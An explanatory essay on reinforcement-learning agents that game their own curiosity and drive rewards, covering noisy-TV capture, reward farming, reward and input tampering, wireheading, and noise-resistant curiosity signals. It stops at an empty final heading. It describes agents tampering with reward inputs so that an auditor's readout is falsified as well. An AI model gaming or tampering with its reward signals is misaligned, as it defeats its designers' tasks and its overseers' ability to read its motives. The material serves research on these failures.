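# Agents that game their own curiosity and drive signals, and what this means for auditing motives

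## Reward, internal drives and three ways to game them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a task, such as winning a game or carrying a parcel to the right shelf. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built agents that generate their own rewards, for example for encountering something they could not predict or for lowering a number that represents hunger. ("Curiosity" and "hunger" are engineers' names for such numbers and imply nothing about experience.) These internal signals can help an agent learn tasks it would otherwise rarely master, but an agent can also learn to raise a signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. This is a problem for engineers, whose agents then fail at their tasks, and for anyone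 trying to use an agent's internal signals to learn what it is pursuing.

### The parts of a reinforcement learner

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a shelf and recharges at a station on the far wall. At each time step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, its battery level, whether it holds a parcel) and takes an *action* (drive, grip, let go, dock). The action changes the state, and the robot receives a reward, which may be zero. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Learning means changing the policy.

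The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Most environments involve chance, so the formal objective is the expected value of this sum under the policy (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*).

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with a corridor of three cells, where stepping out at the bottom end gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0. If γ is 0, only the last step has any value, so an agent further back has no reason to prefer either direction. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle cell can go up or down and expect the same return of 1, since it can always turn round later. If γ is 0.9, heading straight for the exit from the middle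 cell has a return of 0.9, while a detour through the top cell reduces it to about 0.73, so discounting makes the short route the best one.

The agent starts without these values and has to estimate them from its own experience. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm used in several of the experiments below, adjusts the policy a little at a time toward actions that led to more reward than expected. PPO does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one available.

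### Why designers add a second reward

Task rewards often come too rarely to learn from. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 at every other step, and a delivery takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from four options. A robot that acts at random will get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt earns 0, so the robot can't use the reward to tell better policies from worse ones.

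Designers therefore add a reward that arrives more often. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on curiosity signals that resist noise, gives the usual sum:

r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ

The *extrinsic reward*, rᵉ, is the reward for the task the designer wants done. The agent computes the *intrinsic reward*, rⁱ, from its own state, such as its prediction error or the relief of a need. The learner is trained on the sum rᵉ + βrⁱ, where β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. It receives only the total, so it cannot tell task reward from intrinsic reward, and most of the exploits described below depend on that.

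Internal drives can help an agent learn its task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO agents on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 training runs learned the task. With an added reward for relieving three simulated needs, all 20 did. However, further tests traced the speed of learning to one-time rewards for handling the key and the door, which the designer had built into the needs by hand.

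Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, went further and let agents explore for intrinsic reward alone before a separate controller attempted the task. They compared 24 intrinsic reward signals. In tasks that involved moving a simulated body, many of these signals let the controller match an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game that the agents saw as images, the controller reached 51 per cent of a task-trained agent's performance with the best signal, and many other signals gave no benefit over random exploration.

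Four kinds of intrinsic reward matter for what follows. Prediction-error rewards measure the gap between what the agent's internal model predicted and what the agent then observed. Count and novelty rewards are higher for states that the agent has seldom or never visited; one form is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits so far. Learning-progress rewards measure how much the model improves, calculated as the log-probability it gives the latest observation after the update minus the log-probability it gave before. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) traces these rewards to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Homeostatic rewards track the relief of simulated needs. The *drive* measures how far the needs are from their set points, and the reward at each step is the fall in the drive.

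The grouping is not standard. Keller and colleagues put prediction error and learning progress together under curiosity, treat novelty as a second family, and add a third for signals that reward the agent for having control over what happens next. Their scheme does not include homeostatic needs.

### What the designer wants, the signal and the reading

The robot also has a hunger variable, h, which its software computes from the battery voltage and which runs from 0 for a full battery to 1 for a flat one. The designer wants the robot to put parcels on the shelf and not to stop in an aisle with a flat battery. Hunger is a *motive signal*, an internal variable built to drive behaviour, and it tracks only part of what the designer wants. The hunger number on a technician's screen is a *motive readout*, the signal's value as an outside observer sees it.

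It is easy to mistake one of these for another. A technician who sees a hunger of 0.05 may conclude that the robot is doing well, but a robot that has sat on the charger all day gives the same reading, and so does one with a faulty voltage sensor. Even an accurate hunger gauge measures only the battery, not how well the robot is handling parcels.

Researchers have several names for the gap between what the designer wants and what the agent receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) contrast intended with observed rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) contrast an intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, with an implemented reward, which depends only on observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the most explicit version in *Avoiding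 Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a judge looks at the world and issues an "inner" reward, and the agent receives d(inner reward), where d is a function that depends on the state of the world. Normally d leaves the reward unchanged, but if the agent has jammed its reward sensor at 1, d returns 1 whatever the judge issued.

None of these models includes an outside observer, and an auditor's position is worse than one would expect from them. If the robot alters the hunger value before it is copied to the screen, the technician sees the altered number too.

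### Capture, farming and tampering

How the robot can go wrong depends on what the designer rewards. Suppose the designer rewards contentment, 1 − h, at every step. A docked robot with a full battery then earns the maximum reward for as long as it stays there, so it stays. This is *capture*, in which the agent remains, to no purpose, with something in the world that keeps its motive signal high. The charger and the sensor are both working correctly. The best-known case is the noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable images that keeps a curious agent in front of it.

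Suppose instead that the designer gives a fixed bonus for each docking. The robot can now dock, back off a few centimetres and dock again, indefinitely. This is *farming*, the repetition of a rewarded event in the world. Murphy describes the same pattern in a soccer agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of playing the match. In Metoyer's grid worlds, farming means dropping the key and grabbing it again, because each pick-up relieves a need. A known remedy is to give every state a score, called a potential, and reward the agent for the change in score, so that moving away subtracts what coming closer added. Murphy cites a proof that such a bonus changes the total reward only by a constant.

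In *tampering*, unlike in capture and farming, the agent changes its reward process or the values that process takes as input. Everitt and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of tampering.

An agent can change the reward function itself. The robot might overwrite the line of code that turns hunger into reward so that it always returns 1,000. Everitt and colleagues give a partly real example. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to raise the score directly.

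An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and feed it false information. The robot might send a command that sets h to zero without charging. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Metoyer gave agents a *reset action* that sets their needs to zero, and classes its use as input tampering because it changes the need values that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

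Changes to the reward code are easier to detect than false inputs. An engineer can compare the code with a clean copy or run it on test inputs. Neither check catches a false input, because the function still works as its designer wrote it. Everitt and colleagues note that the relation between the world and the input is much harder to query.

Input tampering is also harder to define. A robot that turns its camera changes the input to its reward function, but no one would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when the agent pushes the relation between world and input "beyond its intended range of variation", so the hard cases depend on what the designer intended. Their usage isn't quite consistent either. They begin by excluding the "gaming" of a reward function from reward tampering, and later call input tampering a variety of gaming. For the robot, at least, there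 is a workable test, since it really docks in capture and farming, whereas in tampering its hunger signal falls while the battery level stays the same.

### What "wireheading" means

The word *wireheading* goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and neglected food and sleep. AI researchers share this image but disagree about what counts as wireheading.

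Everitt and Hutter say an agent wireheads when it shortcuts its reward sensor. Their example is a chess program that, once intelligent enough, modifies its sensors to report maximum reward and no longer needs to win. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the word to agents that tamper with the implementation of their reward to give themselves a high score "by fiat". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general-purpose learning agents, applies it to any seizure of the reward signal or the sensors. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the word only for rewriting the source code of the reward function and lists input tampering separately, which would exclude the chess program. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" as their general term and mention that some authors use "wireheading" for interference with the reward program or its output.

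Africa and Ting again use the term broadly, to mean manipulating the measurement process instead of doing the task. They treat it as one kind of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes in a reward. Their case is a language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward. Metoyer uses the term to mean tampering with one's own reward channel, and distinguishes this from farming.

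From here on, wireheading means tampering with one's own reward channel instead of doing the task. The term covers changes to the reward function or its input, but not capture or farming. An agent that resets its needs once and then finishes the task has tampered but not wireheaded, since the tampering did not replace the task.

### A bad reward or a failed learner

When the robot parks at the charger for good, the fault may lie in the reward or in the learning. The earlier version of the reward gives the robot 1 − h at every step. If a delivery round takes 20 steps at an average hunger of 0.4, and a parcel adds 1, a working robot averages 0.6 per step for low hunger and 0.05 for parcels, or 0.65 in total. A parked robot gets 1 per step. Parking is then an *optimal exploit*, the best policy under the reward as written, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

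If a parcel is instead worth 20, working earns 1.6 per step and parking still earns 1. A robot that still parks is passing up reward, which is a *learner failure*. The charger gives reward from the first visit, while a parcel gives reward only after a long sequence of actions that the robot seldom completes by chance, so the policy may settle on the charger before the robot has much experience of the higher reward from working.

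Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is an optimal exploit under simple conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that is always available yields a reward of 1, and honest work yields on average at most some amount *w* below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always takes the wireheading action earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible. An agent that first does one step of honest work earns at most *w* + γ/(1 − γ), even if it behaves optimally afterwards. The shortfall is at least 1 − *w*, which is positive for any γ. In a cruder example, the *AIXIjs* grid world has a tile where the agent can alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, far more than any honest policy can earn.

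Curiosity can fail in this way without any tampering. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment where policies that maximise several standard exploration rewards are worse at gathering information than other available policies.

Metoyer's reset action does not meet the conditions of the proof. Relief cannot exceed the existing need, so a second reset immediately after the first gives almost no reward. A calculation made after the experiments covered 200 sampled layouts of each of two tasks. On every layout, some route to the goal gave more reward than any policy that left the task unfinished. PPO agents with the reset action nevertheless learned DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents that farmed reward by repeatedly grabbing at the key still finished their episodes with negative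 intrinsic returns.

If an exploit is optimal, the designer has to change the reward or remove the opportunity, because more training will only entrench the behaviour. If it is a learner failure, better exploration or a different training set-up may fix it. Because learners can fail in this way, proving that an exploit is not optimal does not guarantee that a trained agent will avoid it. The parked robot is ambiguous in the same way for someone trying to infer motives. If parking earns the most reward, the robot's behaviour at least follows its reward. If delivery earns more, the parking is evidence of where training stalled rather than a good guide to which behaviour earns the most reward.

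## The noisy television: how randomness captures a curious agent

An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors earns more by staying near things it cannot predict. In an unfamiliar room, the reward fades because the agent soon learns the layout, but it never fades in front of a television showing random pictures, where there is nothing to learn. This is the noisy-TV problem, the standard example of capture.

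### How a prediction error becomes a reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, set out the usual design. At each time step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, such as a frame of a video game, takes an action aₜ and receives the next observation xₜ₊₁. The software then goes through four steps:

1. A neural network φ converts the new observation into a shorter list of numbers, φ(xₜ₊₁), known as its embedding.
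2. A second network, the predictor f, takes the old observation and the action and outputs a guess at that embedding.
3. The agent receives the squared distance between the guess and the embedding as its intrinsic reward.
4. The software adjusts f to reduce its error on this transition.

The reward in step 3 is

rⁱ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The predictor works on an embedding because an image contains thousands of pixel values, most of them irrelevant. Burda and colleagues found that predictors using raw pixels performed badly in every environment in their comparison. The squared error is a special case of *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The two agree, up to a constant and a scale factor, if the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve of fixed width.

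Step 4 reduces the reward for familiar transitions as f improves on them, so the policy has to seek out unfamiliar ones. This works surprisingly well in predictable worlds. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments. Their better version outscored random play in three quarters of the Atari games, and one agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

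### The error that training cannot remove

The design relies on errors shrinking with experience, and on random transitions they stop shrinking too early. Suppose that the next embedding, Y, is random with mean μ, and that the predictor has to commit to a guess c before Y appears. The expected reward is then

E‖c − Y‖² = ‖c − μ‖² + Var(Y)

where Var(Y), the variance, is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their own mean. Training can bring the first term to zero by moving c to μ. It has no effect on the second term, which does not contain c. So even a perfect model, one that knows the exact probability of every outcome, leaves an expected reward of Var(Y) at every step.

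Burda and colleagues state the same result for surprisal, where the remainder is the entropy of the transition, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) add in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the reward stays at this level even with infinite experience.

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data can remove it and *aleatoric* if no amount of data can. A curiosity signal should track only epistemic uncertainty, but the squared error includes both. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) divide the error into three parts, which are noise in the world, bias in the model, and variation in the model's predictions caused by limited data. A curious agent should look for places where this last part is large, but they point out that it observes only the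 total error.

### A television against a corridor

For example, a TV might show one of two images, coded 0 and 1, with equal probability at each step. The best guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever image appears, so the reward, which is the squared error, is 0.25 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever has a return of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25.

The agent can also visit a nearby corridor, which it can learn to predict. The first visit gives an error of 1, and each visit reduces the error by a tenth, so the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. If a visit takes one step, the return from visiting the corridor forever is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.2. The TV is worth almost three times as much, even though the agent learns nothing from it.

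The corridor is still the better choice at first, giving more than 0.25 on each of its first fourteen visits and less after that. The best policy is therefore to visit the corridor fourteen times and then watch TV permanently, for a return of about 29. Adding more corridors would delay the switch, but with any finite number, all of them would eventually give less than 0.25. So an agent can explore well for a long time and still end up captured.

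A task reward helps only if it is large enough relative to the curiosity reward. Suppose that reaching a goal ten steps away gives 1 and ends the episode, so an agent that goes straight there gets a return of about 0.91. If the weight β on intrinsic reward is 1, the TV is worth 25 and watching it is an optimal exploit. If β is 0.01, the value that Burda and colleagues used without tuning in several Atari games, the TV is worth 0.25, and an agent that still prefers it is a learner failure. The TV and the goal are worth the same when β is roughly 0.037. Designers seldom know these numbers in advance, because they depend on how much noise the environment contains and how far away the goal is.

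### Schmidhuber's diagnosis

The problem is nearly as old as the idea of artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber's own chronology (2010) dates the first agents rewarded in proportion to prediction error to 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the intended cycle, in which the controller brings about situations that its world model predicts badly, the model improves, the reward falls, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on.

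He then explains that this cycle fails in an environment with chance events. The controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because the model keeps making mistakes there and the controller keeps collecting reward, although no one can expect the model to improve. He adds that regularities that are very hard to learn can cause a similar problem, holding the controller's attention while easier material goes unexplored. He proposes rewarding learning progress instead of error.

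The screen came later, in Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), which describes one agent sitting in front of a display full of white noise and another that always stays in the dark. Neither can learn anything, because the noise is perfectly unpredictable and the dark room is perfectly predictable. Reversing the sign of the reward, so that an agent seeks predictability, would therefore only move it from the screen to the dark room.

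### The maze experiment of 2018

For a long time the noisy TV was mainly a thought experiment. Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms in the Unity game engine to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and everything else gave 0.

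Without a TV, agents trained with PPO on the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time, with either of two kinds of embedding. *Random features* come from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values. *Inverse-dynamics features* come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the observations just before and after it.

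The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. But in long enough runs, agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently.

Retellings tend to omit that last result. Quartz ran the headline *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, and Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) likewise write in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* that the agent in the maze learned to switch channels "forever". The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a TV can make a solvable task much harder to learn. It also used a single maze, and curves in the paper average three runs unless marked otherwise. Burda and colleagues do not explain why some runs escaped. The goal may always have been worth more than the TV, which would fit the arithmetic above, and these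 agents may have happened to reach it often enough to learn this.

Researchers still use versions of this test. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) restates the problem in discussing agents built on language models. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reduces the test to a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where half the cells show patterns that a model can learn and the other half show new random patterns at each visit. The agent's movements are fully predictable, so all the randomness is in what it sees. The main measure is the model's error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps. This tests curiosity more directly than the maze does, because it measures how much the model has learned, while a maze score also depends on finding the goal.

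### Why inverse-dynamics features did not help

The slowdown occurred with inverse-dynamics features even though their inventors chose them partly to avoid this problem. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. An agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely. But the leaves reveal nothing about the agent's own actions, so training a network only to identify those actions does not push it to represent the leaves. If the embedding omits the leaves, errors in predicting them cannot produce reward.

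Pathak and colleagues tested this in VizDoom, a simulator based on the game Doom, by replacing 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels struggled. This is good evidence that the features filter out irrelevant noise, but weaker evidence that they prevent capture, because the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went. The noise could mask the useful part of the reward, but it gave the agent no reason to prefer one place over another.

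If the agent has a remote control and pressing a button changes the picture, a change of picture is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button. Representing the picture then helps the network identify the action, so the picture enters the embedding. The predictor cannot predict which picture comes next, so its error stays high. Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to capture only what the agent can control or be affected by. The TV counts as something the agent can control, although the agent controls only when the picture changes, not what it changes to.

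Jarrett and colleagues therefore distinguish noise that is independent of what the agent does from noise that depends on its state or actions, and note that inverse-dynamics features may fail on noise caused by actions. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, confirmed this weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and trained agents on intrinsic reward alone. Agents with inverse-dynamics features did well without the extra action and poorly with it. So did agents using random network distillation, which many researchers had thought immune.

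### Unpredictable to the agent is enough

The reward depends on the predictor's errors, whatever their cause, and a predictor can make errors even in a world with no true randomness. Burda and colleagues name three causes besides randomness: a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for the pattern, and partial observability, meaning that the agent does not see everything that determines what happens next.

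Partial observability can trap a curious agent even when the TV has no randomness. If the two-image TV repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, a predictor that receives only the current image can do no better than guess 0.5, because each image is followed by a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time. The agent again earns 0.25 per step forever. If the predictor receives the last two images, it can learn the sequence completely and the reward disappears. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the more practical example of a curious warehouse robot that becomes distracted by watching another robot whose goal it does not understand. The second robot may follow a strict plan, but an observer without the plan cannot predict what it will do.

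*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, by the Google researchers Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), describes a case of this kind. Agents in DMLab, a first-person maze simulator, were supposed to search for a valuable object. They also had a laser-like gadget as standard equipment, and agents with the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues spent much of their time tagging walls with it instead of searching. Savinov and Lillicrap liken this to procrastination. The result of a shot is predictable in theory, but they suggest that predicting it in practice takes more knowledge of physics than the agent had.

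In the accompanying paper, Savinov and colleagues report averages over 30 runs. With no task reward, the curious agents scored 72 for area covered, while plain PPO agents, which received no reward of any kind, scored 191. The curious agents' coverage rose early in training and then declined, as one would expect if they turned to the laser once the easier surprises had run out. Without the laser, they still covered less area than the plain PPO agents, scoring 87 against 217, and tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. The researchers suspect that small movements change the view most there.

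Curiosity could still occasionally bring these agents to a distant goal, even while the laser took up much of their time. In a maze where the goal was always far from the start, they averaged 11.2 points against 8.6 for plain PPO, although individual runs varied widely. In an easier maze, they did slightly worse than plain PPO.

### Traps that nobody built

An experimenter added the channel-changing action, but such traps also exist in ordinary environments, including at least two Atari games.

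In Bank Heist, the player drives through four mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Each time the car leaves one maze for another through the side of the screen, the banks reappear in random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed in published gameplay videos that an agent with inverse-dynamics features, trained on curiosity alone, continually entered and left mazes while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would go off. They measured the effect by how much of the screen the car covered in an episode. The agent explored at first, then got stuck in this behavior. Most of the other methods they tested avoided it but didn't explore particularly well either.

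The second case comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms in which rewards are rare. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the game with "sticky actions", a common setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, which would change the whole screen. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for PPO without an exploration bonus. Similar behaviour appeared in PrivateEye and Pitfall!.

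This result qualifies the argument by Mavor-Parker and colleagues that agents cannot trap themselves with sticky actions, because the randomness is independent of the policy. An action is equally likely to repeat everywhere, but the effect of the repeat depends on where the agent is. In the middle of a room, a repeated step shifts the character slightly, while at a doorway it replaces the entire picture. The agent can therefore choose to stand where the noise has the largest effect, even though it can't influence the noise itself.

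It is unknown how common such traps are outside games, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues list the question as one for future research. A robot's cameras would see plenty of shadows, moving people and other machines, all of which are hard to predict. This makes it plausible that such traps are common, but it is not a measurement of how often they occur.

### Is a captured agent gaming its signal?

In one sense, an agent watching a noisy TV is working correctly. Its predictor really is wrong about the next picture, the software calculates the error correctly, and the agent collects the reward its designer specified. On this reading, the designer made the mistake by rewarding surprise when they wanted the agent to learn. Savinov and colleagues ask whether channel switching should be called curious and answer "maybe", adding that it does nothing for the task. Even whether the behaviour is useless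 depends on what the designer wanted. In Pong, agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone kept the ball in play for longer and longer while their scores levelled off. That is a success if the designer wanted them to learn to control the paddle, but not if the aim was to win.

The other reading depends on what sustains the behaviour. An agent watching a TV that changes by itself is merely in a bad location, but an agent with the remote control produces each surprise itself, and it presses the button again because pressing has brought reward. Burda and colleagues describe such an agent as able to "reward itself without making any actual progress". If the picture changes stopped producing reward, further training would give the agent no reason to keep pressing. This comes close to farming, since the agent repeats an event for the reward attached to it.

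The second reading is better for agents that cause their own noise, provided that "gaming" implies no intent to deceive. These agents do not tamper with the signal, but they raise it without doing what it is meant to reward. Calling this cheating would go too far, because the agent does not know the designer's purpose and so cannot disregard it. PPO receives only a single number at each step, and that number does not distinguish a surprise that improved the model from one that did not.

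An outside observer who sees only the curiosity signal lacks the same information. A reading of about 0.25 could come from either the TV or the corridor in the example, since the corridor gives 0.254 on the fourteenth visit. A series of readings would be more informative, because only the corridor's would fall. But a subject that the agent could master only very slowly would also give nearly constant readings, and an observer who mistook them for noise might interrupt an agent that was still learning.

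## Curiosity signals designed to ignore noise

A noisy TV keeps a curious agent watching because some of the agent's prediction error never goes away, however long its model trains. Several research groups have redesigned the curiosity signal so that this error earns no reward. Some designs change what the agent has to predict, some measure distance instead of surprise, some subtract an estimate of the noise, and others reward improvement in the model. Most of these signals fall to zero or below on the two-image TV from the previous section, but they differ in how well they work under more varied noise and in what they still reward.

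### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND) in 2018. The designer creates a neural network f with random weights and never trains it. Another network, f̂, receives the same observation x and learns to reproduce f's output. The intrinsic reward is the remaining error:

rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f is meaningless and serves only as a target for f̂ to learn. The reward works because f̂ predicts f more accurately on observations similar to those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training f̂ on images of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of examples rose. The reward therefore behaves roughly like a count-based bonus.

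Ordinary curiosity requires the agent to predict which picture will come next, while RND requires it to predict only the output of f for the picture that has already arrived, and f always gives the same output for the same picture. Suppose f turns the two images of the TV into the numbers 0.3 and 0.8. Once f̂ has learned both numbers, the reward is zero whichever image appears. The agent still earns a reward in the corridor until f̂ has been trained on enough of it.

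In Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152, against 400 for the agent stuck between two rooms. The average human score is 4,753.

The TV in this example has only two images, but a screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ patterns, so almost every pattern is new to f̂. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that this is why a TV with a remote control trapped RND agents in their video-game tests. They found the same weakness in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, where RND explored well without the TV and poorly with it.

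RND agents also behaved oddly without any TV. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that it happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The way they calculated returns may have contributed. They let the intrinsic return continue past "game over" so that the prospect of losing future novelty would not make the agent too cautious, which also meant that the agent lost little curiosity reward by dying. They ended the task return at "game over" because otherwise an agent could repeatedly collect an early reward and die on purpose to start again.

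### Measuring distance from remembered places

Savinov and colleagues dispense with predicting the future. Their agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode, and a "reachability" network estimates whether it could get from a remembered observation to the present one within k steps. The network learns this from the agent's own recordings, with pairs of observations at most k steps apart as positive examples and pairs much further apart as negative ones. The bonus is

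b = α(β − C)

where C is close to 1 if the memory already contains something nearby and close to 0 if it does not. The constant α sets the scale, and β is 0.5 for episodes of fixed length. The software adds an observation to the memory only if its bonus is high enough, and empties the memory when the episode ends.

Changing the picture on the two-image TV takes one step. If the network has learned this, C is about 1 for both images and the agent loses α/2 at every step. The agent earns up to α/2 for reaching a place far from every place in memory. But because the memory starts empty in each episode, the agent earns the bonus for the corridor again every time, even if it knows the corridor perfectly. The signal therefore rewards covering ground, whether or not the agent learns anything.

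In the maze simulator where curious agents had spent their time tagging walls, agents with the reachability bonus and no task reward scored 475 for area covered, about two and a half times the score of plain PPO.

Savinov and colleagues also put a TV in the lower right quarter of the agent's view and gave the agent an action that changed the TV's noise pattern. In mazes with distant goals, the agent's score fell from 24.7 to 11.3. A version that trained the reachability network alongside the policy fell from 40.5 to 12.5. Both still beat plain PPO, at 6.1, and prediction-error curiosity, at 5.7. Some of the loss comes from having a quarter of the view blocked and one more useless action to learn about. An agent rewarded for its true position on the map, which the TV can't affect, also fell, from 54.3 to 35.4. It lost about a third of its score, while the reachability agents lost more than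 half, so the noise probably interfered with their bonus as well.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

The *aleatoric mapping agents* of Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract the part they expect to be noise. Their network has two outputs, a prediction μ̂ of the next observation and a predicted variance σ̂². For an observation consisting of one number s, the reward is

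rⁱ = (s − μ̂)² − ησ̂²

and for an image the software adds this up over the pixels. The weight η determines how much of the predicted noise to subtract.

The network learns the variance from its own errors. Training minimises

(s − μ̂)²/σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

A larger σ̂² reduces the first term but increases the logarithm. If the average squared error is E, the minimum is at σ̂² = E/λ, so with λ = 1 the predicted variance settles at E. On the two-image TV, the guess of 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25, so the predicted variance also becomes 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is zero.

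The corridor earns a reward because its errors are at first larger than the network predicts. But the training rule responds to the size of an error regardless of its cause. If the model learns the corridor slowly, the predicted variance can rise to match errors that further training would have removed, and the reward disappears too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may subtract more than noise. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where an exploring agent most needs them.

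The method also needs λ to be tuned. In MiniGrid with λ = 0.1, agents found 92 new states with the TV and 100 without it. With λ = 1, they found 5 with the TV and 85 without it. By the formula above, λ = 0.1 gives a predicted variance ten times the average error, so the method would subtract far more than the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set negative rewards to zero in these grid worlds to compensate for such overestimates. The good result in MiniGrid may therefore come more from suppressing familiar errors in general than from estimating the noise accurately.

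In Bank Heist, an agent that predicted pixels and subtracted the noise discovered that the police would not chase it if it robbed no banks. This gave it very long episodes to explore in. It covered the mazes well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the other.

### Disagreement between models, and a test from 2026

Another way to filter out noise is to train several predictors from different starting points and reward the agent for the variance of their predictions. On the two-image TV, all the predictors converge on 0.5, so the variance and the reward are zero, even though every prediction is wrong. In an unfamiliar corridor, their predictions differ until they have trained on enough data. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that such an *ensemble* withstood the TV in MiniGrid but not in Mario, where it did especially badly with random pixels.

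In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested six existing signals and a new one, with and without noise that depended on the agent's actions. All agents learned from intrinsic reward alone. On three noisy MiniGrid tasks, success rates fell to almost zero for methods without an ensemble, including RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity. Agents using an established ensemble method or the new signal kept solving the tasks throughout training. The new signal starts from disagreement and subtracts what earlier steps of the same planned route would already have revealed, so an agent cannot earn the full reward repeatedly by planning to revisit one uncertain junction.

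This supports the earlier finding that an agent with a remote control can get stuck under RND. It does not show which repair is best, because the comparison left out aleatoric mapping agents and learning-progress signals. On one noise-free task, the new signal also had about half as many successes as a method that rewards visiting a wide spread of states.

### From error to improvement

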